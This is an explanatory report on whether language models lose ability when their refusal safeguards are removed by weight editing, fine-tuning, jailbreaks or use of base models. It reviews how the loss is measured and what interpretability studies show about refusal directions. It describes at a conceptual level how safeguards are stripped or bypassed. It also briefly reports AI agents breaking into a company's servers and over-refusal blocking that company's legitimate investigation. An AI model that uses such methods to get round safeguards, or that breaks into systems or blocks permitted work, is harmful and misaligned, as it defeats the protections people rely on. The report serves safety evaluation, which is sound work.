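# Do AI models keep their abilities when their safeguards are removed?

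## Safeguards and the ways they are removed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets through training. Developers train most of these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network, and many place further controls around the model when they offer it as a service. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with a dangerous request. Users and researchers have found several ways to remove safeguards or get round them. A model that no longer refuses may be less capable than before, and researchers have to test each method to find out how much ability the model loses.

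### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a model in stages, starting from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, they run an immense quantity of text through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but has no particular tendency to give useful responses. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions like it, since a web page could plausibly continue either way. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls base models generally unsuited to specific practical applications.

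Instruction training turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the procedure at OpenAI. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained the company's GPT-3 model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its outputs earned higher predicted rankings, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, which is very little data compared with a pretraining corpus. Even so, the contractors preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the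 original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Refusal training uses the same techniques with different examples, rewarding the model for refusing dangerous requests. Many developers also construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. This training doesn't necessarily erase the knowledge that would have gone into the refused answer. To remove that knowledge, a developer has to keep hazardous material out of the pretraining data or try to remove the knowledge with further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint publication of the governance organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, describes filtering the pretraining data as one of the most durable defences available.

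Models also gain ability after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from these later stages, which now include reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The later training that taught a current model to refuse may therefore also have given it some of its skill.

### Trained refusal and external filters

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes the refusal behaviour. An external filter is separate software that the provider runs alongside the model. It inspects the user's request, the model's output or both, and can block what it detects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build such a filter. Developers write rules in ordinary language for which categories of content to permit and which to restrict, then use the rules to produce labelled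 examples for training the filter. The list of permitted content is meant to limit over-refusal, which is when harmless requests are refused because they look harmful.

Over-refusal can block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, the guardrails on leading commercial models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation as a suspected attack. The company used downloadable models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

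A filter can also redirect a request to another model instead of blocking it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A weak answer to a risky question on such a service is therefore poor evidence about the main model's ability, because a different model may have written it.

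Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference between filters and trained refusal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two products have identical weights. Fable 5.1, the public version, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, relaxes some of them. It still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models, probably because of its training. Anthropic writes at one point that Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards", so it does not use the word consistently. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version for internal testing, which follows instructions without refusing.

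An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Whoever runs it on their own hardware can leave out the filters, and Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested how consistently models refuse terrorism-related requests, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 (CBS News, *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). After someone edited the weights to remove its refusals, the same model scored about 3. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless", which is too strong for a model that nobody has modified.

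### Four routes to an unsafeguarded answer

Someone who has a model's weights can edit them directly. The best-known edit is directional ablation, often called abliteration, which removes an internal direction associated with refusing, without further training. A related method changes the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the stored weights alone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that both methods require access that users of a hosted model do not have.

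People who want a stripped model, one whose trained refusals are gone, don't have to make it themselves. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This already happens on a large scale. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face with models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. The count shows how available such models are but doesn't measure how well they work.

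Fine-tuning removes safeguards by training the model further until it complies with requests it used to refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so safeguards can be lost by accident. Fine-tuning does not always require having the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration that fine-tuning removed safeguards from both the open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, and infers that most commercial models have the same weakness.

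That inference is becoming outdated. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of services it is retiring, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and will stop accepting new training jobs from remaining customers on January 6, 2027. However, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a fine-tuning service for some hosted Gemini models.

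A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It does not change the weights, so it works on both open-weight and hosted models, although hosted models may also filter requests and answers. Bengio and colleagues report that many current models resist most familiar techniques, but that attackers keep finding new ones. One public exercise collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

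The remaining route is to start from a base model, where the developer has published one. It has not yet gone through refusal training, so the user has nothing to remove. It also lacks instruction training, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of base models, counts answering questions correctly among the things that later training is meant to teach. Hosted base models are uncommon, and OpenAI scheduled two older ones, babbage-002 and davinci-002, for shutdown on September 28, 2026.

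| Route | What changes | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing, including directional ablation | The weights, without training | Works | Does not work |
| Removal by fine-tuning | The weights, through training | Works | Only where the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Jailbreak | The prompt | Can work | Can work, if it also gets past any filters |
| Base model | Nothing | Needs a published base version | Rarely on offer |

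### A thin layer, or part of the whole

There are two rival expectations about how removing safeguards affects a model's abilities. One is that the model should be as able as before and willing to answer anything. On this view, pretraining supplies the knowledge and much of the skill, and refusal training, which comes late and uses comparatively few examples, affects only whether the model uses them for a given request. The OpenAI experiment lends this some support, since a few tens of thousands of prompts changed the model's behaviour drastically with only small losses on public tests. Dombrowski and colleagues ask whether safeguards truly mitigate dangerous capabilities or "merely suppress them".

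The other expectation is that removing refusal damages the rest of the model. A neural network has no separate part for refusing. Many of the weights that contribute to a refusal may also help the model understand a request or compose a reply, so an edit aimed at refusals may disrupt those abilities. Hobbyists worry about this too. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, an article about a YouTuber's modified model, uses the phrase "brain damage" for what happens when the process removes too much.

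Some evidence for such entanglement comes from the opposite operation, training a model to respond in a certain way. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training lowered GPT-3's scores on several tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called the loss an "alignment tax". (The narrower term "safety tax" refers to ability lost through safety training.) The researchers greatly reduced the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the procedure. So changing how a model responds can affect unrelated abilities, but the size of the effect depends on the training method. This result does not show whether the same holds when someone removes a model's refusals.

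Removing safeguards can do lasting damage to a model only if it changes the weights. A jailbreak leaves the weights alone, but the model's answers may still be worse than its normal ones. Researchers call the share of accuracy lost in this way the jailbreak tax. Nothing has been removed from a base model, so any weakness it shows reflects training it never received. Ablation and fine-tuning both change the weights, but by different means, so finding that one does no damage is weak evidence about the other.

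### Why the answer matters

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them, so they have to judge beforehand what other people could do with them. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract by modifying the model, rather than rely on how the model behaves as released. They consider unrestricted release appropriate only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned variants.

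How to estimate that risk depends on which expectation is right. If refusals come off cleanly, the abilities of the original model are a fair guide to those of a stripped one. If removal does serious damage, the same estimate will be too high, and the developer would have to test stripped versions to find out by how much. (Further training can also add ability in a dangerous field, which would make the estimate too low.)

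Dombrowski and colleagues found few published tests of this kind in 2025. As far as they could tell, Meta and Alibaba had evaluated their models' safety without first trying to remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations at all. By contrast, OpenAI tested adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company found that these versions did not reach its high capability thresholds.

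The answer also matters to anyone who counts on stripped models giving poor answers. The thousands in circulation are less dangerous than their willingness to comply suggests if their answers tend to be muddled or mistaken, but not if they answer as well as the originals. Compliance scores do not show which is true. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, for example, measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, and CBS News notes that it does not measure whether a person could act on the answer. Providers of hosted models have a similar interest in whether a successful jailbreak gives the user the model's full ability or something worse.

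### The test sets

To look for lost ability, researchers give a model the same fixed set of questions before and after removal. Six of these sets, or benchmarks, come up repeatedly:

- MMLU contains multiple-choice questions, with four options each, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question and more problems that require reasoning.
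- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems in words, each of which takes several steps to solve.
- GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web.
- HumanEval contains 164 short programming tasks in Python, and the score depends on whether the model's code passes automatic tests.
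- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains nearly 4,000 harmlessly worded multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain that safety-trained models rarely refuse WMDP questions, which are harmlessly worded. Researchers can therefore measure what a model knows separately from whether it will comply with a dangerous request. A multiple-choice score is still only a proxy, because picking the right option from four is much easier than writing a correct and usable answer.

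## How capability loss is measured

Removing a model's safeguards can change how often it answers dangerous requests, how often its answers are right, and how closely its text matches what the original model would have written. Researchers measure these separately, and the results can conflict. A claim that removal reduces a model's ability by 2%, or by a quarter, therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

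### Accuracy before and after

The simplest approach is to give the same test to the model with and without its safeguards, then subtract the second score from the first. If the original gets 80% of the questions right and the stripped model 78%, the loss is 2 percentage points. Dividing that loss by the original score gives the relative loss, here 2.5%. The same 2 points would be a relative loss of 10% for a model that started at 20%, so it helps to know both figures.

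On multiple-choice tests, the relative drop in score understates capability loss because guessing alone gets about 25% on questions with four options. If a model scored 80% before its safeguards were removed and then lost all its ability in the subject, its score would fall to about 25%, a relative loss of 69% rather than 100%.

### Accuracy among answered questions

Jailbreaks need a different calculation, because the model may go on refusing some of the questions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, leave those refusals out:

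> jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when nothing makes it refuse. The researchers separately report how often the jailbreak gets the model to answer, because otherwise a jailbreak that rarely works would look the same as one that always works but produces bad answers.

The formula requires questions with known answers and a version of the model that answers them freely. Dangerous requests usually lack both. Judging whether a set of weapon instructions would work takes expertise that most graders lack, and nobody can tell whether the jailbreak caused a poor answer or the model could not have given a better one anyway. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring how well models answered harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then making the models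 refuse those questions.

The tax can still understate the loss of ability. The baseline covers every question in the test, but the jailbroken score covers only the ones the model answered, so the tax will be too low if a jailbreak tends to work on easier questions. The researchers also require answers in a prescribed format, so a reply too garbled to follow it may count as a failed jailbreak and leave the tax unchanged.

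### Effective dangerous capability

A model that knows a great deal and refuses everything is of little use to a criminal, and so is one that agrees to everything and knows nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two considerations in one number:

> effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy on a proxy test

One study measures compliance with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and accuracy with the harmlessly worded WMDP questions. It calls the difference between the results of the model without safeguards and those of the original the safety gap. The researchers would have preferred a set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of none, and publishing one could be dangerous.

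Compliance and accuracy are measured on different questions, so their product is only an indirect estimate of how often a model would answer dangerous requests correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Guessing also inflates it. A model that complied with every request and picked its WMDP answers at random would score 0.25, even though its answers would be useless.

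### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 80% of test questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Removing its safeguards lowers its test score to 78% and raises its compliance to 95%. Jailbreaking the original model instead gets an answer half the time, and 60% of those answers are correct.

| | Original | Stripped model | Jailbroken original |
|---|---|---|---|
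| Requests answered | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% | 60% |
| Fall in accuracy | – | 2 points | 20 points |
| Relative loss (for the jailbreak, its tax) | – | 2.5% | 25% |
| Effective dangerous capability | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The original model is the most accurate, with the stripped model close behind and the jailbroken model a distant last. The stripped model has the highest effective dangerous capability, followed by the jailbroken model and then the original. Removing the safeguards made the model slightly less accurate but increased its effective dangerous capability about 18-fold, almost entirely because it now complies with dangerous requests.

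A model that complies more often can have a higher effective dangerous capability even if it loses much of its accuracy. If stripping had cut the model's accuracy to 50%, its effective dangerous capability would still be 0.48, well above the jailbroken model's. A second jailbreak that kept the full 80% accuracy but got an answer only 10% of the time would have no tax, yet its effective dangerous capability would be just 0.08.

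Which measure is more useful depends on what the misuser can do. A low success rate matters less to someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of producing an answer, three attempts would produce at least one 87.5% of the time. But retrying doesn't make up for the 60% accuracy unless the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Divergence from the original

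An edited model can keep its test score and still write differently. To detect this, researchers compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual measure is KL divergence:

> KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the original model gives a token, and q is the probability the edited model gives it. If the two models give every token the same probability, the divergence is zero. If the original model is 90% likely to begin with one word and 10% likely to begin with another, and the edit changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04.

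Software for removing refusals often calculates this for the first token of the answer only, which is quick. But two versions can begin an answer the same way and part company fifty words later. The alternative is to take a complete answer written by the original and work out how probable each of its tokens is under both versions:

> whole-answer divergence = average over the answer's tokens of (ln p − ln q)

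A result of 0.1 means that the edited model typically gives each token about 90% of the probability that the original gave it.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) calculates both figures for 56 edited models and compares them with the change in each model's average score on five ability tests. First-token divergence had almost no relationship with that change (a rank correlation of −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one). The correlation for whole-answer divergence was −0.48, so models whose answers diverged more from the original model's tended to lose more ability. A low first-token figure is therefore poor evidence that an edited model kept its abilities. It is even weaker evidence when the software tried many versions of the edit and chose one partly because that figure was low.

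Even the whole-answer measure only detects change. A model that became blunter or wordier would diverge from the original without necessarily knowing any less.

### Refusals scored as wrong answers

An ordinary test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a change in willingness to answer can look like a change in ability. Suppose the original model had refused 95% of the questions in the worked example. It would have scored 4%, by answering 5% of the questions and getting 80% of those right. The stripped model would have scored 74%. Removing the safeguards would appear to have made the model much more knowledgeable, when it had actually lost 2 points. Counting refusals as wrong answers would also raise the jailbreak tax from 25% to 62.5%.

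For each multiple-choice question, Dombrowski and colleagues look at the probability that the model's reply would begin with A, B, C or D, and take the most likely letter as its answer. They ignore what the model writes, so the method works even if the model would have refused. However, it tests what the model would pick immediately, and many current models do better when they can reason first.

### Damage that multiple choice misses

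Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuned models kept their accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test, but another AI model typically rated their answers to open-ended trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The multiple-choice results alone would not have shown this loss.

Tests of compliance have a similar limitation. Young stopped each response at 512 tokens, and about two-thirds of the non-refusals reached that limit. In those cases, a judge could see that the model had started to help, but not whether it would have finished the task. Young also switched off the models' reasoning, so the study does not cover models that reason at length before answering.

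### Who decides what counts as a refusal

The compliance rate makes up half of effective dangerous capability, so any error in it also distorts that measure. The easiest way to calculate it is to search each response for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and count everything else as compliance. This method counts responses that change the subject, ramble or make no sense as compliance. It also counts a full answer as a refusal if the answer includes a disclaimer with one of the listed phrases.

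The alternative to a keyword search is an automatic judge, an AI model that reads the response and classifies it. Young applied both methods to the same responses from 42 edited models, expecting the keyword search to find fewer refusals than a judge called WildGuard. When the search covered only the first 100 tokens, the two methods' average refusal rates were within half a percentage point of each other. For individual models, the rates differed by 7 points on average, and neither method's was consistently higher. When the search covered the full response, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than the judge's, mainly because it matched phrases late in long answers.

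Researchers often express agreement of this kind as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the original models, the keyword search and WildGuard agreed on about 92% of responses, with a kappa of 0.73. On the edited models in Young's main study, they agreed on about 72%, with a kappa of 0.40. Kappa was only 0.18 on eight edited models that other people had published, where the keyword search found refusals in 23% of responses and WildGuard found them in 6%. Keyword matching is therefore least dependable on edited models, whose compliance researchers most want to measure.

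WildGuard's judgments may be wrong, because nobody checked the responses by hand and WildGuard has never been validated on edited models. It agreed well with a second AI judge, at a kappa of 0.82, but the two judges could share the same faults. Young cites an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench, that compared several methods with human labels. Keyword matching reached a kappa of 0.37, WildGuard 0.61, and judges specially trained for the task about 0.81. These results are a good reason to prefer a judge to a keyword list, but a kappa of 0.61 still allows for many errors.

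*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges in conditions unlike those in which their developers had validated them: responses distorted by an attack, responses from an unfamiliar model, and harms that are harder to recognise, such as subtle propaganda. In some cases the judges did little better than chance, and adjusting the threshold for calling a response harmful did not fix the problem. This is another reason for caution, because a model stripped of its safeguards is unfamiliar to the judge, and a jailbreak can distort the responses.

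A response can be harmless even when the model doesn't refuse. In Young's main study, a separate classifier labeled 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. Two studies could report very different compliance rates for the same model if one counted every non-refusal and the other counted only harmful answers.

### Noise

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and it would differ slightly with another set. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is roughly the square root of a × (1 − a) / n, where a is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. A model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points on HumanEval's 164 tasks and 1.3 points on a test with 1,000 questions. Young's scores had standard errors of 0.7 to 3.9 points, and Young treats differences of 1 or 2 points as noise.

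The 2-point loss in the worked example would be hard to establish. With 1,000 questions and the two scores treated as separate estimates, the data would be consistent with anything from a 1.6-point gain to a 5.6-point loss. Distinguishing a 2-point loss from zero would take about 3,200 questions. Because both versions answer the same questions, researchers can get a more precise estimate by checking which answers changed. Even so, when someone claims that removal is harmless because the score fell by only a point or two, the test was often too small to tell.

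Testing a model on more questions doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the removal itself. Young repeated ten of the edits, changing little besides the random starting point of the search. Each time, the share of harmful prompts the model refused changed, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in one case by 25.2. A result from a single edited model may therefore reflect that attempt as much as the method.

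### Faults blamed on the edit

Before-and-after comparisons only work if nothing else has changed, and models downloaded from the internet often differ in more than the edit. Their publishers may have quantised them (stored the weights with less precision to save memory) or supplied a different chat template, the file that arranges the user's message and other instructions into the format the model expects. Either difference can affect the model's answers.

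*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether editing models to remove their safeguards changed how they made decisions, by asking original and edited models to predict whether Polish share prices would rise or fall. The pilot had two problems: the original and edited models had been quantised with different software, and their answers were unstable. In 45% of cases with five runs each, the runs gave conflicting predictions from the same evidence. With unquantised models and a cleaner set-up, the figure was between 5% and 9%, and the pilot's main finding no longer held.

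The second problem, in the new data, was an outdated chat template that the publisher of an edited Gemma model had included. It garbled the instructions by wrapping them in stray brackets and symbols. Fafuła found this by comparing the files of each pair of models and checking the exact text that reached each model. He discarded the affected run and repeated it with the same edited weights and the original model's template. The edited models still predicted rising prices more often than the originals, so the template did not cause that difference.

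Scoring software can fail as well. One program that Young used dropped the first word of every piece of code before testing it, so working code scored zero. This kind of fault is easy to spot when every score is zero, but it would have hidden any loss of ability, because the original and edited models would both have scored zero.

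## What refusal training changes inside a model

If safety training only added something small that diverts dangerous requests, removing a model's refusals would leave its knowledge intact. Researchers can look for such an addition in open-weight models by comparing the weights before and after training. They can also record a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to properties of the text, such as whether it asks for something harmful. They can test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour or is only correlated with it by shifting the activations along that direction and observing how the output changes.

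Much of the evidence that refusal is separate from ability comes from three studies from 2024. They tested models such as Llama 2, which are far weaker than current ones and answer without reasoning first, so their findings need checking against later work.

### A small change that acts on dangerous requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models on an artificial language, which let them control exactly what the models learned. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, because neither makes a request dangerous by itself. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is giving the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. Once the models could carry out instructions, the researchers trained them to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, which stood in for a refusal. To isolate the effect of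 this training, they subtracted the old weights from the new:

> safety change = weights after safety training − weights before it

The change that safety training made to the weights greatly affected how a layer processed unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones. It pushed the activations for unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights hardly used, so these inputs formed their own cluster. When the researchers added more of this change to the weights, the model resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe inputs that the change barely affected them. If real models work this way, a jailbroken model processes a dangerous request much as it would a harmless one, and any loss of accuracy comes from the wording of the prompt.

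A null token is much simpler than a refusal, and these models had far less knowledge to lose than a language model does. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared base models with chat versions. The chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

### The first few words

Each token in a model's answer depends on the tokens before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. They gave 330 harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the corresponding base model begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its share of harmful responses fell from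 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had received no safety training, but it had already learned in pretraining how text with that opening usually continues.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that chat and base models gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. When given the start of a harmful answer, the chat models often continued it, and they did so in more than half of cases once the start was long enough.

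Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and don't write replies that start to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for these missing examples, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the early tokens most, and it raised the Llama 2 model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few training steps. A method that only has to change how answers begin could leave the rest of the text, and the knowledge in it, almost unchanged. But when safety training included examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, it affected later tokens too, and the model often resisted attacks better.

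### A few percent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight's contribution to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to ordinary replies, then singled out the weights that mattered for the first but not the second. They did the same for "ranks", simple components that add up to a full table of weights.

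Removing less than 3% of the weights made the smaller model comply with nearly every harmful request, while its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. One edit that removed about 2.5% of the ranks left accuracy at 0.58, and the model then complied with 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use and more than 90% under attack.

An accuracy of 0.5 is a low threshold for calling a model unharmed. Three of the six tests offer two options per question and the others usually four, so guessing would score about 0.38 on average. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase about 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. The compliance figures come from searching for refusal phrases, which is unreliable on edited models.

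The losses were this modest only because the researchers spared the weights that ordinary replies also need. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores, whether or not ordinary replies needed them, accuracy dropped to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing just the highest-scoring rank out of 4,096 cut it to 0.38. Some of the weights that matter most for refusing evidently matter for other tasks too, so even a tiny edit to them can ruin the model. The overlap was greater in the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, than in the layers that process each token separately, the kind Jain and colleagues analysed.

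Wei and colleagues also tried to protect refusals by freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning. Even with two-thirds of all weights frozen, training on ordinary instructions raised compliance with harmful requests to 89%. They suggest fine-tuning may create new routes around the refusal mechanism instead of removing it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

If fine-tuning bypasses the refusal mechanism, a model stripped of its safeguards may still represent harmful requests as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply should begin. The models' activations grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful at the last token of the message, and mainly by whether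 the model would refuse them at the last added token.

From these two positions the researchers derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Pushing the activations along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers designed a test where the two should have opposite effects. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to control how the model replies rather than how it assesses the request. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to comply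 with harmful requests, the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) describes a similar split in three small models that pass text through the same layers several times. With only one pass, a model with 1.4 billion parameters kept 96% of its harm detection, 40% of its task ability and 16% of its refusal, measured by what the paper calls the refusal gap. Refusal faded much faster than harm detection in all three models, but clearly faster than task ability only in this one, which still lost most of its task ability.

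### One direction or several

Refusal may have several parts. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another. Pushing along any mixture of the directions in a set strengthened refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Typical cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.4 to 0.6, yet pushing along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper explains this by proposing that the categories share a core and have additional features that affect the style of the refusal.

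*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two of these parts in an experiment on Gemma 2 9B. Disabling one set of internal features cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every prompt in a second group, which was about the model itself. Disabling another set cut refusals in that second group to 35%, but refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. These percentages came from a search for typical refusal phrases. An AI judge found that the second edit had mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers, and that only 10% of the replies did more than refuse or deflect.

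Young points out that removing several directions takes away more of a model's capacity than removing one, but removing several may not be necessary. Young also cites work on Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones only modified it. Newer models have not become uniformly harder to strip of refusal, as they might have if developers had spread it more widely through the weights. Young edited five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. After the edits that remove refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it.

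### The case for entanglement

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) disputes that safety occupies a region of its own. The researchers studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. They then trained the models further on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The mathematics updates improved accuracy more than equally large updates along random directions, and the updates from harmful answers made the models more harmful. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two and discarded the part of the update along the main directions, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

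Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the updates from safety, harmful and mathematics training overlapped. If safety had its own region in the model, safety and harmful training should both have changed it, in opposite ways, and their updates should have overlapped most. Instead, the greatest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates or, in models the researchers had trained on safe answers, between the mathematics and safety updates. They conclude that any training has a large effect along the directions these updates share.

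This does not rule out the small, separate part that Wei and colleagues found, because Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the largest changes to the weights, whereas Wei and colleagues found their few percent only after setting aside everything that ordinary replies needed. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations with many of the same main directions, but the two groups can still differ consistently along one direction, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The entanglement results are better evidence that finding where safety training changed the weights most is not enough to isolate refusal.

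### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so a refusal can take shape long after the first few tokens. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied four such models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026). Three had learned to reason by imitating larger models, and the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was trained specifically to reason about safety rules. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought were much more consistent in whether they refused than answers that shared only the prompt. Whether a model refused therefore depended partly on its chain of thought.

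The researchers looked more closely at prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In a Llama model that had learned by imitation, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether the model would refuse. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually. This difference may come from how the models learned, but the models also differ in size.

Removing the refusal direction made all four models more compliant, though less reliably than in older models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by a relative 5% to 30%. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in models that reason.

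By contrast, *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports almost no loss from the same kind of edit in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, whose MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 74.8%. The other five models' scores changed by less than a point. However, the test allowed only four tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Both results could be right if removing refusal leaves quick recall intact but disrupts long chains of thought. Qwen3-8B was in both studies, but its refusal direction came from different data in each, so the edits may differ as well as the tests.

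### What each picture predicts

| Picture of refusal | Expected cost of removing it |
|---|---|
| A small change that acts only on dangerous requests | Little or no loss on harmless tasks |
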